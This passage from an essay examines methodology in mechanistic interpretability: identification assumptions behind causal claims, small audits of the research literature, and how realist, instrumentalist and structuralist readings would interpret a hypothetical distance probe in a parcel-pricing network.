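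Neither philosopher's argument supports the no-ontology claim. Kieval even describes the network as the user of its learned representations. The dispute is about whether scientists can treat the inside of a network as a model of the world, and a network might well rely on categories that make it a bad model. Duede warns against treating conclusions about the network as conclusions about its subject matter. If the Fragile Families network turned out to use a category of carers, we would have learned something about the network, but we would still not know whether carers affect grades.

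### An intervention that works for the wrong reason

Interventions are better evidence than probes, but they rely on assumptions too. Give the original clinic network two more hidden units, s and t. Unit s holds the number of dogs but has outgoing weights of zero. Unit t has outgoing weights of 2 to both outputs, but it is always 0 when the network runs normally. The sum s + t then equals the number of dogs on every visit, so a probe might settle on it. To test this reading on a visit with one dog, a researcher raises both units equally until the sum is 5:

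| | s | t | s + t | Change in each output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 0 | 1 | none |
| After | 3 | 2 | 5 | +4 |

The interpretation passes because four extra dogs should raise both outputs by 4, but the network doesn't use s or t to count dogs. The intervention worked only because it switched on a normally inactive unit. Makelov and colleagues described illusions of this general kind in 2024, a year after a prominent paper used similar interventions to identify a circuit for sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi.

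To conclude that the network counts dogs with s + t, the researcher has to assume that the intervention doesn't activate a pathway that is normally inactive. Econometricians call this an identification assumption, a condition that must hold for the evidence to establish a causal claim. They are expected to state such assumptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) argues that interpretability researchers should do the same.

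### Two audits of the literature

Lin and Liu started with 10 papers they had picked to cover four kinds of method. A single coder classified them. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of these assumptions. Five treated a score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as enough to support a causal claim, and three did so partly. The other two distinguished the score from the claim, and both were mainly critiques of existing methods.

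Two coders then classified 30 papers, and again neither found a section on assumptions. But they saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the year and venue, so they couldn't tell whether the full papers had one. Lin and Liu still write that none of the 30 papers has such a section, though they criticise others for making claims that go beyond the evidence.

The coders also had trouble agreeing on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions partly or not at all. Their disclosure labels matched on 57% of papers, compared with about 42% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but it might equally mean that the coding rules were unclear or that abstracts are too short to judge. Either 19 or 26 papers substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how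 disagreements were resolved.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for them, and found that about half could suggest more than the evidence supported. For example, "encodes" can imply that a network uses some information when a probe has shown only that the information is there. The result depends on how strongly one reads such verbs, and Joshi and colleagues accept that many may just be conventions of the field.

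Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, looked for a deeper assumption, whether authors think that networks discover structure or that people impose it. The method is a decision tree with three questions:

1. Does the paper treat a network's components as things in their own right, or only as nodes in a web of relations? If only as nodes, the paper is "eliminative".
2. If they are things in their own right, is the structure discovered or imposed? Words like "uncover" suggest discovery, and words like "construct" suggest imposition.
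3. If the structure is discovered, is it a pattern in the world, which makes the paper realist, or an abstract mathematical object?

Of five papers, three treated structure as imposed, one treated it as mathematical, one was eliminative, and none was realist. Culcu concludes that machine learning has overwhelmingly adopted a pragmatic view of networks as useful constructions.

Five papers can't support that. Even if a third of the field were realist, a random sample of five would contain no realists about 13% of the time, and this sample wasn't random. Culcu chose the papers partly because they were accessible to a non-specialist. Three are general discussions of interpretability or explainability, and a fourth is the Hookers' paper on naked predictions. Culcu also did all the coding alone, and some of it is debatable. One essay is coded as treating structure as imposed partly because its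 author wants interpretations to serve human goals. That is a view about explanations, and someone could hold it while believing that networks discover real structure.

Research on the insides of language models often sounds more realist. Williams and colleagues quote one review that describes the goal as finding "the true, disentangled features" and another that describes carving networks "at their joints". Anthropic's conjecture that a large enough dictionary might contain a model's true features also sounds realist.

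### One probe and three conclusions

In a hypothetical case, a network prices parcel deliveries from the names of two towns. Researchers train a linear probe to detect whether the towns are more than 80 km apart in a straight line. The probe is right for 95% of new pairs, and the researchers report that the network represents distance.

Suppose that four of the towns, A, B, C and D, are evenly spaced around a circular lake, with a 200 km road along the shore:

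| | Straight line | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring towns, such as A and B | 45 km | 50 km |
| Opposite towns, such as A and C | 64 km | 100 km |

With a cut-off of 80 km, A and C are close together in a straight line but far apart by road. If 5% of the test pairs are like this, and both distances give the same label for the rest, a probe that tracked road distance perfectly would score 95% on a test of straight-line distance.

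A realist believes the network may have found a quantity that exists whatever anyone calls it, so there is a fact about which distance it is. The realist would first look at the errors. If nearly all of them are pairs on opposite sides of water, the network has probably learned road distance and the researchers gave the probe the wrong labels. The realist would then change the encoded distance to see whether the price changes accordingly, and check whether networks trained on other companies' prices encode the same quantity.

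For an instrumentalist, "distance" is a good label if people can do something useful with it. A probe that scores 95% might be accurate enough to find mispriced parcels. The next test would be whether it finds more pricing errors than looking up the distances on a map, and whether it still works in another country. If labels for road distance and straight-line distance were equally useful, the instrumentalist would see no further question about which is correct.

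A structuralist thinks we can learn how the network's states are related to one another, but not what quantity they stand for. A yes-or-no probe reveals little about relations, so the structuralist would look for a way to read a number for each pair of towns and check whether the numbers fit on a flat map. Road distances around the lake don't fit, because A and C are 100 km apart and B and D are each 50 km from both. On a flat map, B and D would both have to be exactly halfway between A and C, but they are 100 km apart by road. If the network's numbers fail in this way, they aren't straight-line distances. But no test of this kind could show whether they stand for kilometres or for hours of driving at a constant speed.

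Joshi and colleagues lean towards the structuralist reading. They argue that experiments can only narrow the options to a class of descriptions that fit the evidence equally well, as two coordinate systems can describe the same points. They also give instrumentalists a practical reason to care about the difference between the two distances. Success on one task is evidence about another only if it rules out explanations that would fail there. In a region of fjords where 40% of pairs were like A and C, the probe that scored 95% would score only 60%.

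A careful team could run all these tests whatever its philosophy, but its philosophy matters more when the results are messy. If two dictionaries for the same model share fewer than half their entries, a realist will want a better method, an instrumentalist may keep whichever dictionary works, and a structuralist will look for what the two have in common. One paper can therefore report the low overlap as a failure of the method and another as a finding about the model.

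### Stating assumptions or staying agnostic

Lin and Liu propose that authors say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and, if so, what kind of evidence supports it. In the main text, authors would list their assumptions and, for each important one, give a test, an estimate of how the results would change if it were false, or a finding that would count against it. They would also have to explain how their conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

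The parcel researchers claim only that a probe can read certain information, but it would also help them to write down their assumption that no other kind of distance could produce their score. Testing the probe on towns across lakes from each other would take little work and could overturn their result.

Some people see interpretability as engineering, and Lin and Liu reply that anyone can avoid the requirement by not making causal claims. Others think it is too early for formal standards, and Lin and Liu reply that authors need only state what their experiments already require. Lin and Liu also worry that the lists could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to look for real tests. This is a serious risk, since authors who have to test only one assumption can choose the one most likely to pass.

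A greater limitation is that people can list only the assumptions they have noticed. Li and colleagues would probably not have written "we assume that the network tracks the colour of the discs". Stating this assumption might have helped someone else notice it, but it seemed too obvious to mention.

Another response is that a young field should avoid committing itself. Barez and colleagues "remain agnostic about the precise mathematical form features take". This caution is reasonable, because if the field had defined features as single directions, the circle of weekdays would not have counted as a feature. Barez and colleagues also point out that a direction that makes a model more likely to refuse requests need not be the only way the model represents refusal.

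Their definition still has other kinds of commitments. They allow for concepts that people have no words for, but when they explain the term "feature", they reserve it for representations of concepts that people can interpret. A category peculiar to the network could then be a concept whose representation doesn't count as a feature.

Every sparse autoencoder design has assumptions built in, even when the researchers using it define "feature" without committing to what features are. Barez and colleagues describe existing methods as approximations shaped by their assumptions. A survey can reasonably leave the nature of features open, but researchers who report what one method found should also say what it could not have found. For example, the parcel network's linear probe could not have found a distance stored in a strongly nonlinear form, or any quantity that nobody thought to label.
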